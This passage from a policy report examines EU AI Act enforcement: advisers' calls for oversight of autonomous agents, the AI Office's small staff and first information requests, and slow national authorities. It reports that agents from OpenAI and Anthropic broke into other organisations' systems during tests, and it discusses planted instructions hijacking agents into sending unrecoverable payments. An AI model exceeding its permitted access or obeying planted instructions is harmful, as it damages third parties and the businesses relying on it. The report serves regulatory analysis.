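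The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* identifies wider gaps, describing the Act's coverage of malicious use as uneven because the Act leaves some risks to sectoral or national law. In November 2026, two groups of Commission advisers, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want the EU to enforce its existing laws fully and let regulation develop with the technology. They also recommend stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

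That last recommendation departs from Annex III, which classifies systems by use. A rule based on autonomy and reversibility could cover the furniture maker's agent, because it sends money that may be impossible to recover. Such a rule could, for example, require confirmation through a separate channel before any agent pays a new account. But legislators would have to define an agent, or list its powers, and vendors could design around either. A rule that covered every office assistant with an email tool would also burden many small companies for little benefit.

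Better guidance and standards would probably be enough for high-risk agents, since Article 15 already covers planted instructions. Guidance and standards would not help a company whose agent falls outside Annex III, or one that loses money because of a stranger's agent. The argument for new rules is stronger in these cases, and narrow rules on payments, message records and proof of fault look more workable than a general law on agents.

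### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff in July. Uuk cites a New York Times figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit two months later. That is a small team to oversee the most advanced models, and it will also take on the agents that the Office supervises directly.

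Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. A vendor whose model supplier withholds required documentation could use one of these channels.

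The AI Office's first major cases concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed.

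Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing, because it generally exempts research before release. The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This dispute should not matter when a stranger hijacks an agent after release. But the cases show how much the Office depends on developers to report what happened. Soares also says that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another incident in May.

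In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. To verify claims about resistance to planted instructions, the EU would have to attack the models itself or pay independent testers to do so. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The tender for help with evaluating agents could add expertise. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

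National authorities will supervise most high-risk agents, and some of these authorities are further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight Member States had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The remaining countries have until December 2027 to find staff who can judge a loan agent's test file, and they will compete for those staff with the companies they supervise.
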